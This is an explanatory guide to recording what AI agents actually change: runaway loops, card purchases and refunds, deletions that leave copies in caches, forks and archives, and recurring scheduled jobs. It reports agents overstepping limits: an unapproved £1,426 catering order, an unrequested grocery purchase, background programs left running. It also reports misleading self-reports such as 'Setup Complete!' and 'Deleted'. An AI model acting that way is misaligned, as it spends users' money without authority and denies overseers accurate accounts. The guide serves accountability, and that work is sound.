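The same gap can exist between two products from one company. AWS warns that Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, one of Amazon's own databases. Moore's advice covers email but not instant messages or texts, so a program that turns emails into chat posts may drop the label.

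A firm can stop this loop by putting the label in the data itself. The workflow could write the invoice number into a field on the ticket and issue nothing if that field already contains a number. The field stays with the ticket whichever service handles it next. For loops that nobody has foreseen, AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity or spending. An alarm can detect a loop whose path nobody knows, but only after the loop has done some damage.

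### Loops inside and between AI agents

An agent's own program can loop too. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects (under 1% of those searched). However, the tool looks only for loops visible in the code, and its low rate of false alarms does not show how many it missed.

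Many agent frameworks offer a limit on the number of steps. Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave it out or put it where it doesn't cover the whole loop. In one project, the code keeps calling the model as long as the model's replies contain web search requests. The code has a command to end a loop, but it applies only to the inner one, which goes through the search requests in a single reply. The outer loop has no limit on time or the number of calls.

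*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting the number of steps, such as to 25, checking for repeated actions, and returning to the user if the agent gets stuck. Checking for repeats is less useful when two agents are talking to each other, because every message can be different.

Shapira and colleagues tried to cause loops on purpose in February 2026, using two OpenClaw agents called Ash and Flux on the chat service Discord. They made four attempts:

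- They asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- They asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!"
- They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
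- They told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The agents went on to design a protocol for working together, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Two versions of the study differ on how long the last attempt lasted and how it ended. The February version, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and that the owner intervened after more than a week. The later version reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February and ended when the agents stopped their own relay jobs. It links to the chat logs but gives no token count. The shorter duration seems more reliable because it is a correction that readers can check against the logs.

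Even the higher figure, 60,000 tokens, would cost only 60 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The background programs matter more for a manifest, because an author who copied "Setup Complete!" into it would leave out two programs that were still running.

These loops show what can happen but not how often, because the researchers were trying to provoke failures and gave the agents far more freedom than OpenClaw's security advice recommends. The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Ash and Flux seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Anyone writing a manifest should check who or what triggered each message before reporting a loop.

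## Following a purchase into other parties' records

When the agent orders the €480 projector, the payment passes through several companies besides the shop, and each makes its own record. The firm can read only its card statement and the shop's order page.

### The four steps of a card payment

The firm's card comes from one bank, the *issuer*, and the shop collects card payments through another, the *acquirer*. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. A payment processor connects the shop to its acquirer, though one company sometimes acts as both processor and acquirer.

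| Step | What happens | Who writes a record |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The issuer agrees to the payment and sets aside €480 of the firm's credit | Shop, fraud-screening service, processor, network, both banks |
| Capture | The shop asks its processor to collect the money, often when the goods ship | Shop, processor |
| Clearing | The acquirer sends the final amount through the network, and the issuer posts it to the firm's account | Processor, network, both banks |
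| Settlement | The issuer pays the acquirer, and the shop receives the money minus fees | Network, both banks, processor, shop |

The firm's account shows a pending entry after authorisation and a posted entry after clearing. Settlement adds no further entry, so the manager can't tell from a posted charge whether the shop has been paid yet.

Failed payments leave records too. A fraud-screening service may keep a declined order's fraud score and delivery address and use both to judge the firm's next order. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) warns that fraud systems may flag agents' legitimate purchases, leading to declines or cancellations. An agent could correctly write "Ordered projector" after the shop confirms the order, but the order could be cancelled before the manager reads the message.

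### Three entries and a €15 cost

Suppose the €480 covers a projector and a ceiling mount, which the shop ships separately. The projector is too dim for the room, so the manager returns both items, and the shop keeps €15 as a return fee. To keep the dates simple, assume each charge posts on the day the shop captures it.

| Date | What happened | Still pending | Posted that day | Net cost so far |
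|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Issuer authorised the order | €480 | Nothing | €0 |
| 4 March | Shop shipped the projector | €180 | €300 charge | €300 |
| 6 March | Shop shipped the mount | €0 | €180 charge | €480 |
| 20 March | Shop refunded the return | €0 | €465 refund | €15 |

The net cost is 300 + 180 − 465 = €15. Three posted entries remain on the account, none of them for €480 or €15. If the manifest read "Projector cancelled", the manager would expect no entries, and a bookkeeper who found the €300 charge might report it as fraud.

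The account could be more complicated than this. Some processors allow only one capture per authorisation, in which case the shop would need a second authorisation for the mount. A statement that closed on 15 March would include both charges but not the refund. If the shop charged in dollars, the issuer would convert the refund at a later exchange rate than the charges, so the net cost would no longer be exactly the fee.

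### Stock, delivery, tax and advertising

The purchase also changes records unrelated to the card. The shop's stock system subtracts one projector. If that takes the count from five to four, and the shop reorders at four, its software may order ten more from the wholesaler. The return puts one projector back on the shelf, or on a list of opened goods at a lower price, but it doesn't cancel the order for ten.

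The carrier now has a name and address for two deliveries and one collection. The firm can usually follow all three on a tracking page for a while.

Tax records matter more to the firm, because its own must be correct. If the price includes value-added tax at 20%, the shop's invoice shows €400 plus €80 of tax, which the firm may be able to reclaim. After the return, the shop issues a credit note, and the shop and the firm both correct their figures but keep the original invoice. A bookkeeper who reads "cancelled" may not know to look for a credit note, and the firm could reclaim too much tax.

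Many shops also report their sales to advertising companies to measure which adverts worked. An advertising company might credit the projector sale to an advert on a page the agent opened, and the shop may never report the return. The firm has no access to the advertising company's record, though the manager may suspect it exists when adverts for projector screens start to appear.

### Cancelling, refunding and disputing

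A *cancellation* stops an order before the shop has taken the money. The shop releases the authorisation, the pending entry disappears (sometimes after several days) and no charge posts. Buyers can usually cancel only until the goods ship, which may be within hours. On 5 March the manager could still have cancelled the mount and freed €180 of credit, but the €300 charge for the projector would have stayed.

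A *refund* compensates for a purchase with a second payment in the opposite direction, and the original charge stays on the account. The deadline for requesting one depends on the shop's returns policy and the law. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but that right generally doesn't cover a firm buying office equipment, so the manager has to rely on the shop's policy.

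In a *dispute*, or chargeback, the firm asks its bank to take the money back. The issuer assigns the case a reason code and reclaims the money from the acquirer through the network. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery. Visa and Mastercard allow 120 days for many kinds of dispute, but the period and its starting date depend on the reason, so the manifest's author should ask the firm's bank for the actual deadline. The shop usually pays a fee for each dispute, and a shop with too many can face higher charges or lose its ability to take cards.

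There is no single €480 charge, so the manager would have to open two cases to dispute the whole order, one for €300 and one for €180. If the shop had already sent its refund, the firm could temporarily get back €945 on a €480 order, and the shop would have to prove that the refund and the disputes covered the same purchase. A manifest that lists the refund makes the manager less likely to dispute money the shop has already returned.

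It's less clear what a bank should do when the cardholder authorised the agent but not the purchase. The manager gave the agent the card, so the charge is not fraud in the usual sense, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Evidence of what the manager approved would help the bank decide, and some new payment schemes are designed to provide it.

### What agent-payment schemes return

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is an open standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that for purchases in ChatGPT, the shop calculates tax, checks the payment for risk and charges the card in its own systems. The shop then reports to ChatGPT whether it has accepted the order, but keeps the risk score behind that decision.

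Later updates to an order arrive by webhook. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* lists six order statuses: created, manual review, confirmed, canceled, shipped and fulfilled. None means "returned", so the projector order would presumably stay "fulfilled", and the €465 would appear in a separate list of refunds. Each refund has an amount and a method, either original payment or store credit. The manifest should record the method, because a refund in store credit would return none of the €480 to the firm's card.

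The shop also handles refunds and disputes, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, and its name appears on the card statement as if the customer had bought from its website. So a bookkeeper can't tell from the statement that an agent placed the order.

Google's shopping service uses a different standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which preserves more of an order's history. The protocol's *Order Capability* says an order must list every item that was ever on it, with the original and current quantities. Refunds and cancellations appear as separate adjustments, with negative amounts for money going back to the buyer. Shops should add a new adjustment for each change, but those that keep no history may overwrite the old one.

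Each update contains the whole order in its current state. Shopify's *Order webhooks* tells developers to treat the latest update as the source of truth and not to reconstruct an order from past ones. The latest update works well for showing a customer where a parcel is, but a manifest based on it can miss intermediate steps that matter, such as a cancellation that the shop later reversed. The protocol also advises the agent's platform to discard order data it no longer needs for active shopping. This protects the buyer's privacy, but it means the manifest's author should copy the relevant details early.

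A third scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), focuses on proving what the user agreed to. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed *mandates*, one for the goods and one for the payment. The user can either sign the exact order or sign a set of limits in advance and have the agent later sign an order within those limits. The shop and the payment processor each check their mandate and return a signed receipt of acceptance or rejection.

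If the user has signed limits in advance, the agent may not present another such mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one. An agent that follows this rule therefore has to stop if a receipt goes missing. The payment software in Trofimov and Novikov's example instead paid the supplier twice.

In a dispute, the two mandates and two receipts together can establish what the user approved and what each company saw. The specification leaves open how long anyone must keep them and how a bank should use them. The receipts are issued before any delivery or refund, so they cover neither.

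Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, objects that Google's tracking doesn't help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve. Signed mandates could help the manager show that the purchase wasn't approved, but that wouldn't get the money back.

An approval is also useful only if it applies to the purchase the agent made. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that must save a signed record of each decision before it releases a payment, so that a crash can't leave a payment with no record. While designing tests for the system, Arslan found that it could apply a person's approval to a different proposal, which turned an approval of 100 into one of 1,000,000. The system had passed its own audit. AP2 guards against this by tying each mandate to a digital fingerprint of the exact order. A manifest's author can do a simpler version by listing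 the approved items and amount next to the charged ones.

### How far the schemes had got by late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy directly in ChatGPT. The company later shifted towards shops' own apps, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). Google began offering purchases through its AI search and Gemini app in Canada on 4 November 2026, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026).

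The current version of AP2, 0.2, added payments with no human present, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google has donated the protocol to the alliance and says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that one reason was to keep it independent of any one platform. The alliance's chief technology officer, Kaushik, writes that today's payment systems assume a human at the checkout and offer limited support for evidence of what the user intended.

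The card networks have their own agent programmes, including Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Visa, Mastercard and American Express also worked on the payment tool that OpenAI announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user approves each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint, and the network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real one. A bookkeeper may find that the digits on the shop's receipt don't match the firm's card.

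Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. Even after a payment is approved, the order isn't placed until the shop confirms it, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). The wallet is currently open only to some US subscribers with US-issued cards.

Walmart's plans may help with the firm's side of the record. MediaNews reports that the retailer announced separate profiles for agents in October, so that customers can see an agent's purchases apart from their own. By default the customer approves each purchase, but can let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $200.

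All these schemes record what the shop accepted or what the user approved. The author still has to read the card statement to find the charge that posted. None of the schemes shows the fraud score, the settlement between the banks, the wholesaler's order or the advertising report.

### Purchases nobody approved

One of the seven agents organising the networking event that Gaskell promoted placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its email access as a result. Semafor learned of the order from Gaskell's raw logs. Taking away the agent's email might prevent another order, but it doesn't cancel the first one. Semafor does not report whether anyone paid the caterer, or whether the caterer bought food or turned down other work. A manifest would need to cover all of this.

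The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records a smaller case, in which a user reportedly asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices and the agent bought $31.43 of groceries.

Each purchase above was a single order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer, with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order. A misleading page in one seller's catalogue convinces the agent that a rival seller has nothing to offer, and it places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

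Every order respects the limit, but together they could cost two million rupees, about 333,000 of it overpayment. The rival loses sales, and if the supplies affect safety, the manufacturer's workers may also be at risk. Darapaneni and colleagues call this the *externality of action*, meaning harm from an agent's action to people who had no part in the decision to delegate. They argue that a clerk who misreads a page places one bad order, while an agent repeats the mistake in every order the page influences until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent.

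The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since a clerk who believed the page would probably still believe it a week later. The stronger point is that an agent can place many more orders between two reviews, so a review schedule that suited a clerk may be too slow.

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a formula for how many orders a person should review. Let *a* be the share of orders that go out unreviewed, *c* the cost of reviewing one order, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed order, and β how strongly errors spread from one unreviewed order to others. The expected cost per order is:

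T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

If *h* is below *c* and β is above zero, the cost is lowest at:

a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

with a maximum of 1. If *h* is *c* or more, a person should review everything. With β at 1.5 and *h* at 0.3 times *c*, the best share of unreviewed orders is 78%. Raise *h* to 0.8 times *c*, and it drops to 8%. A firm that counts only its own overpayment and ignores the harm to outsiders would therefore leave far too many orders unreviewed.

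Nobody has measured *h* or β for a real agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the percentages are only illustrative. The example still supports Ding and colleagues' advice to link each action to the record behind it, because anyone who finds one bad order could then search for the other 39.

### What to write for a purchase

| Field | Entry for the projector on 21 March |
|---|---|
| Seller, order number and items | Projector shop, order 7731: one projector, one ceiling mount |
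| Who approved it, and for how much | Manager, €480, 2 March |
| What the agent relied on | Note that the old projector had failed |
| Authorisation | €480 on 2 March; nothing still pending |
| Posted charges | €300 on 4 March, €180 on 6 March |
| Refunds and method | €465 to the card on 20 March |
| Net cost | €15 return fee |
| Current state of the goods | Shop has received both items back |
| Where the figures come from | Card statement and shop's order page, both read on 21 March |
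| Open deadlines | Last day to dispute the fee: ask the firm's bank |
| Records not checked | Shop's stock and wholesale orders, fraud screening, advertising |

On the first afternoon, most of these fields are still empty, so the line can be short: "Ordered projector and mount, order 7731. Bank has set aside €480; shop has charged nothing yet." After the return, the author should replace it with "Bought and returned projector and mount: charged €300 and €180, refunded €465, net cost €15. Shop may have reordered stock; not checked."

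## Checking which copies survive a deletion

Deleting data can leave copies behind. A manager who reads "Deleted shared folder (40 files)" in the agent's records may therefore wrongly assume that nobody can read the files any more, or that they can't be recovered if someone needs them.

### Four meanings of "delete"

A delete command does one of four things, depending on the system and on whose account sends it.

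| What the command does | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a link | Someone takes a colleague's file out of their own view | The file, for everyone else |
| Moves the file to a bin | The owner deletes a file in Google Drive | The file, until the bin empties |
| Marks the data for later erasure | A service hides the file now and clears the storage in a later clean-up | The stored data, which the provider may be able to recover |
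| Destroys the stored data | A program overwrites the file, or destroys the only key to an encrypted one | Only copies held elsewhere |

According to Google, people who don't own a file in Google Drive can't delete it, only remove it from their own view. If a colleague owns the 40 files, the agent's clean-up may change nothing for anyone else, and it would be false for the agent to report the files as deleted.

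According to Google, other people can still open a Google Drive file after its owner moves it to the bin, where it normally stays for 30 days. They lose access when the owner deletes it permanently. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* suggests making someone else the owner before that happens if collaborators still need the file. Google also says users may be able to recover files that have been "deleted forever", so that phrase doesn't prove the stored data is gone.

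In the office task, the client's link had stopped working by the same afternoon. On Google Drive, this would suggest that the agent had permanently deleted the files, because a link to a file in the bin would still have worked.

Deleting one item can also leave a related one in place. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a conversation removes its shared link. But if the conversation has a scheduled task (an instruction that ChatGPT carries out at set times), the deletion only pauses the task, and any shared link to the task still works. Anyone who has scheduled the task from that link has a separate copy in their own account, and deleting the original doesn't remove that copy.

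### Nine places to look

| Place | How the copy gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The service saves earlier versions as people edit | Usually as long as the file, or until the service's limit on old versions |
| Synced devices | A program copies the folder to laptops and phones | Usually until the device next connects |
| Recipients' downloads | Someone saves or forwards a file | Until each holder deletes it |
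| Backups | A scheduled program copies the whole drive | Until the firm's retention period ends |
| Delivery-network caches | Servers near the reader keep a page so that it loads faster | Seconds to months, depending on the page's settings |
| Search indexes | A search engine's crawler (a program that collects web pages) reads a public page | Until the search engine updates or removes the entry |
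| Web archives | An archive saves a public page | Indefinitely, unless the archive excludes it |
| Repository forks | A programmer copies a project's code | Possibly as long as any fork exists |
| Training datasets | An AI developer collects public pages or other text | Until the developer removes it, which may be never |

Version history matters most when an agent deletes part of a file. If the agent removes a salary from a document, anyone who can open the earlier versions may still be able to read the figure.

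Unlike most other copies, those on synced devices are normally deleted too. A laptop that was switched off still has the 40 files but may remove them soon after it reconnects, so a manager who wants to rescue them should ask the laptop's owner to copy them elsewhere before going online. For a manager who wants the files gone, the risk is that someone restores a backup for another reason and brings them back.

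Training datasets are the hardest to check. The firm usually can't find out whether a developer collected a page, and deleting the page doesn't change a model already trained on it.

An agent can also leave copies behind when a step fails. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that sends a restaurant the user's address while trying to make a booking. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address, so the manifest should list that copy too.

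The list should also include the agent's own memory, which may hold a summary or a few names if the agent read the files before deleting them. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, warn that deletion gets harder when an agent's memory is intertwined with its tasks. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement. The firm can often search the agent's memory and logs. It should also check the manifest, because a list of deleted files could preserve a title such as "Dismissal letter, A. Khan". Most readers need only a count of the files, so the author can keep the names in a restricted log.

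### How long a cache can serve a deleted page

Suppose that one of the 40 files is a price list that the firm also published as a web page, and that the agent deletes the page too. A *cache* is a store of recently fetched pages. According to RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching*, the standard for web caches, a cache can normally reuse a stored page without checking with the original server as long as:

freshness lifetime > current age

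A website can set the lifetime in seconds with an instruction called max-age. A common-looking value such as 86,400 is 24 hours. If a client opens the price list at 11:59, a delivery-network server near her may save a copy. The agent deletes the page at 12:00, when the copy is 60 seconds old, so the remaining lifetime is:

86,400 − 60 = 86,340 seconds, or 23 hours 59 minutes

Until 11:59 the next day, that server may give the old prices to anyone whose request reaches it. It could discard the copy sooner, for example to free up space.

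A copy's age includes the time it spent in earlier caches, so passing it to a second cache doesn't reset it. But two caches may have fetched the page at different times, so one reader can get an error while another still gets the prices. A manager who checks from the office and finds the page missing can't conclude that it is gone for everyone.

If the website sets no lifetime, a cache may estimate one from the date of the last change. The RFC Editor gives 10% of the time since then as a typical setting, so a cache might keep using a price list last edited 100 days ago for another 10 days. After the lifetime ends, the cache normally has to check with the server. It may still serve the old page if it can't reach the server, or if the website or the reader's software has explicitly allowed this.

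The agent's own delete request may clear some caches, but only those it passes through on its way to the server. Many delivery networks also let customers clear a cached page. The agent should do this right after the deletion, and the manifest should record the time of both steps. Neither step removes the copy in a browser tab that someone has left open.

### Shared chats in search results and archives

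In 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation by link could also choose to make it discoverable by search engines. Fast Company then found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. OpenAI withdrew the option and started working to get the indexed conversations removed (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found that nearly 50,000 conversations had disappeared from Google's index, but 110,000 complete conversations were still in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked the archive to exclude them and that the archive would probably honour such a request.

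The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) described the archived conversations as accessible "through internet searches". Digital Digging reported more narrowly that Google no longer listed them but anyone with the archive's address for a conversation could still open it. A manifest needs the same precision because a conversation can be removed from Google and still be online. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gives a higher number for the archive, but that number includes conversations with several other chatbots, so it doesn't show that the number of ChatGPT conversations grew.

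OpenAI now says shared pages are not intended for search engines, but warns that anyone with a link can forward it. If a recipient has continued a shared conversation, deleting the link does not delete their private copy.

The same kind of exposure happened to Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. The conversations soon disappeared from Google, but many of the links still worked, according to Nolan's *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that documents and small apps made with Claude still appeared in search results after the conversations had gone. Anthropic told Axios that shared pages become searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can find it, and that outside services may archive them.

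Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found two conflicting instructions on Claude's site. The robots.txt file instructed crawlers not to open shared conversations, and each page came with a "noindex" instruction for search engines not to list it. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never reads the noindex instruction, and Google can list an address it has found elsewhere without opening the page. The journal checked the site on 27 July and couldn't establish whether the noindex instruction was already there when Google found the pages.

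An agent told to hide a page could easily make the mistake of blocking crawlers first, which stops them from reading a noindex instruction. It should add the instruction and leave the page open to crawlers until the search engine has dropped it. If the contents are sensitive, it should take the page down first.

### Code that stayed reachable

A *repository* stores a project's code and its history, and each saved change is a *commit*. A *fork* is a copy of a repository that someone else can develop separately. Forks on GitHub are not fully separate, because GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network (Leon, *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, 2024).

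If the owner of a public repository deletes it, GitHub makes one of its forks the new root of the fork network. Anyone who has the identifier of a commit from the deleted repository can still reach it through any fork. This includes commits made after the fork was created, even if the fork's owner never copied them. A commit from a deleted fork also remains reachable through the original repository.

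Leon looked at three popular repositories from one large AI company and found 40 working access keys in deleted forks. He also found that a technology company had accidentally published an employee's private key and immediately deleted the repository, but he could still open the commit through a fork. TechTarget's *Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed forever* reports that GitHub confirmed this was normal behaviour for its platform. No test could show that the data will be accessible "forever", as Leon puts it, and GitHub may change the design, so an author should check its current documentation.

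Copies can also survive outside GitHub. In *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the security company Lasso reports that one of its own repositories, briefly public by mistake, was still available through Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot was apparently using pages saved by Bing. Lasso then listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, kept those that GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for saved pages. It recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 keys and other secrets.

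Microsoft classed the problem as low severity but removed Bing's links to saved pages within two weeks. People could no longer open the saved pages through those links, but Copilot could still retrieve their contents. On 14 January 2025, after the change, Copilot provided Lasso with code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. Someone who had tested only Bing's links would have wrongly reported the copies as gone.

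Leon and Lasso both work in the security business and use alarming language, but the responses from GitHub and Microsoft support their main findings. They also give sound advice, which is that a firm should replace any password or access key that was in a deleted file. A copy of the file may last for years, but the old password or key in it will no longer work.

### Whom to ask for removal

Each kind of copy needs a separate removal request, and the person harmed often can't make it. According to Search Engine Journal, a Claude user can stop sharing a conversation, but only Anthropic can control the instructions its site sends to Google and request removal of the address. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* notes that removing a page from Google's results doesn't remove it from the web or from other search engines. For the archived ChatGPT conversations,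 Graham likewise expected OpenAI to make the request.

Some privacy laws let people ask OpenAI to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. A successful request doesn't by itself prove that the information is gone from a training dataset.

Anyone can ask a recipient to delete a download, and a contract may oblige the recipient to agree. The firm usually can't verify the deletion, so the manifest should record who reported it. For example, "Client reports deleting her copy, 4 March" is more accurate than "client's copy deleted".

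### What GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information about identifiable living people. A *controller* is whoever decides why and how to use that data. The firm is the controller for the shared folder. Article 17(1) requires a controller to erase personal data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws the consent its use depended on and the controller has no other legal ground for keeping it. Two other provisions cover copies held by others.

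Article 17(2) applies if the controller has made the data public and must now erase it. The controller must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using the data that the person has asked them to erase any links to it or copies of it. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient to whom it has disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This applies whether or not the data was ever public. If the person asks, the controller must also say who the recipients were.

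Suppose the folder contains a former employee's CV, which the firm sent to the client, and the firm also published her profile on its website. If she asks for erasure and has a valid ground, the firm must tell the client under Article 19. Under Article 17(2), it must also take reasonable steps to tell the search engines and archives that hold her profile. The firm is responsible for copies on its own staff's work laptops, so it must erase those itself.

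Both provisions require the firm to pass on the news, but neither makes it responsible for whether the others comply. Each recipient has to work out its own duties. Article 17(3) also removes the duties in Article 17(1) and (2) where keeping the data is necessary for any of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task in the public interest
- public health
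- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it
- legal claims

A court can also stop a deletion that the user has requested. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted at users' request (Willison, 2025).

Deleting files in an ordinary tidy-up doesn't by itself trigger these duties. A price list isn't personal data, and Article 19 concerns erasures that Article 17(1) requires. But if the agent deletes the folder without first saving the list of its collaborators, the firm may no longer know whom to tell about the CV.

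### The shared folder, copy by copy

Suppose the agent saved that list of nine collaborators, including the client, and permanently deleted the 40 files at 14:10 on 2 March. The firm keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, and the last one contains all 40 files. The manifest's author then asks the nine what they have. Two colleagues had downloaded the whole folder for a trip, and the client has an old version of one file. The other six report no copies.

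The agent deleted 40 files, but at least 121 copies remain. The backup contains 40, the two laptops contain 80 in total, and the client's computer contains one.

The author can't be certain that no other copies exist. One of the six may have forgotten an email attachment, and any of the nine may have forwarded a file to someone who isn't on the list. If anyone with the link could open the folder, the list doesn't cover everyone who had access.

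| Part of the entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Removed | All 40 files, permanently deleted from the firm's drive at 14:10 on 2 March |
| Persists | All 40 in the backup until 1 April; full copies on two colleagues' laptops; client's old version of one file |
| Cannot be known | Copies that collaborators forgot or forwarded |

The next steps depend on what the manager wants. If the deletion was a mistake, the firm should restore the backup before 1 April and send the client the current version of her file. If the files had to be deleted, the firm should ask the two colleagues and the client to delete their copies, and make sure nobody restores the folder from the backup in the meantime. The manager could not have learned from the original line, "Deleted shared folder (40 files)", that either choice was still open or that restoring the files had a deadline.

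## Accounting for delayed and recurring effects

The firm's backup of the 40 deleted files expires on 1 April, a month after the agent finished its chores, and no tool call records the expiry. The weekly report will also keep having effects until somebody stops it.

### Four kinds of delayed effect

| Kind | Example | When it takes effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled once | Email set to go out on Monday at 9:00 | At the set time | Its only run |
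| Recurring | Weekly report | At each interval | An end date, or a person who stops it |
| By-product timer | Free trial that becomes a paid subscription; bin that empties after 30 days | When the period runs out | Someone cancels the trial or rescues the files in time |
| Conditional | Mail rule that forwards every message from one client | Whenever a matching message arrives | Someone deletes the rule |

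The sender can delete a scheduled email until it goes out, but nobody can recall it afterward. The manifest should therefore give the sending time, and the manager should get the manifest before then. One-off jobs tend to turn off automatically after they run. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a one-off cloud task does this and then appears as "Completed".

A recurring job is harder to find when it was created as a side effect of another action, because the agent may never have asked for it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains why some users receive a "Weekly finances update" they didn't create. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create that task automatically. An agent that made the connection could truthfully report "Connected bank account" and leave out the job that now runs every week.

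A job triggered by an event has no scheduled next run to record. ChatGPT can start a task when a Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel or when a GitHub pull request changes. OpenAI allows up to 720 such runs a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks, so a record such as "Created rule for client emails" could represent no runs or hundreds.

ChatGPT's monitoring tasks check for changes on a schedule and send a notification only when they find a relevant one. A completed run can use part of the plan's allowance even if it posts nothing, so a task that sends no notifications may still be running.

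### One line, 52 runs and 624 emails

Suppose 2 March is a Monday and the agent sets the report to go out every Monday from 9 March. By the following 1 March it will have run 52 times:

52 × 12 = 624 emails

The manifest records all of these emails in one line, "Created weekly report (12 recipients)". The total number of emails can only be forecast, and it depends on where the job runs. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* lists three places Claude Code can run it. A cloud task runs even when the manager's computer is off. A desktop task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so the recipients may miss a report over a holiday. A task that belongs to a single Claude Code session runs one last time and expires seven days after it is created, to limit "how long a forgotten loop can run". A weekly report set up that way would go out once or twice, as 12 or 24 emails, but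 the manifest line would be the same.

The run history doesn't show how many emails went out. Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" describes how a session ended, not whether Claude did the work. A run that couldn't reach the email service could still be listed as a success, and the problem would appear only in the transcript. The author should count messages in the sender's mailbox instead.

The line's meaning also changes, although its wording stays accurate. Suppose the outside consultant's contract ends on 30 April. She receives eight reports as part of her work, then 44 more containing the firm's figures after she has stopped working for it.

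The data can change too. Suppose the report counts open support tickets, and in early September the firm moves to a new helpdesk. The job still reads the old one, where staff close the last few tickets and nobody opens new ones. From 7 September, the remaining 26 reports all give a false count, in a total of 312 emails, and a reader could easily conclude that the firm needs fewer support staff.

An agent that writes each report from scratch might notice that the count has stopped changing. But a Claude cloud task normally starts a new session for each run, so the agent would have to look up earlier reports to compare. Ding and colleagues use "stale commitments" for cases like this, in which an agent resumes an obligation after the conditions behind it have changed. They add that most research on agent memory measures whether the agent remembers a task, not whether it updates or drops the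 task correctly.

### Who owns a job after the task ends

The agent's work on 2 March takes a few minutes, but the report job stays in someone's account. According to Anthropic, a Claude cloud task belongs to the person who created it and isn't shared with teammates. Anything the task does through connected services appears under that person's name. If the agent used the manager's account, all 624 emails seem to come from the manager, who may not have written or read any of them.

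A new cloud task also includes all the owner's connected services by default, and Claude can read and write to them. The report needs the helpdesk and email, but the task may also have access to the calendar and the accounts unless someone removes them. The manifest should list the services the task can use.

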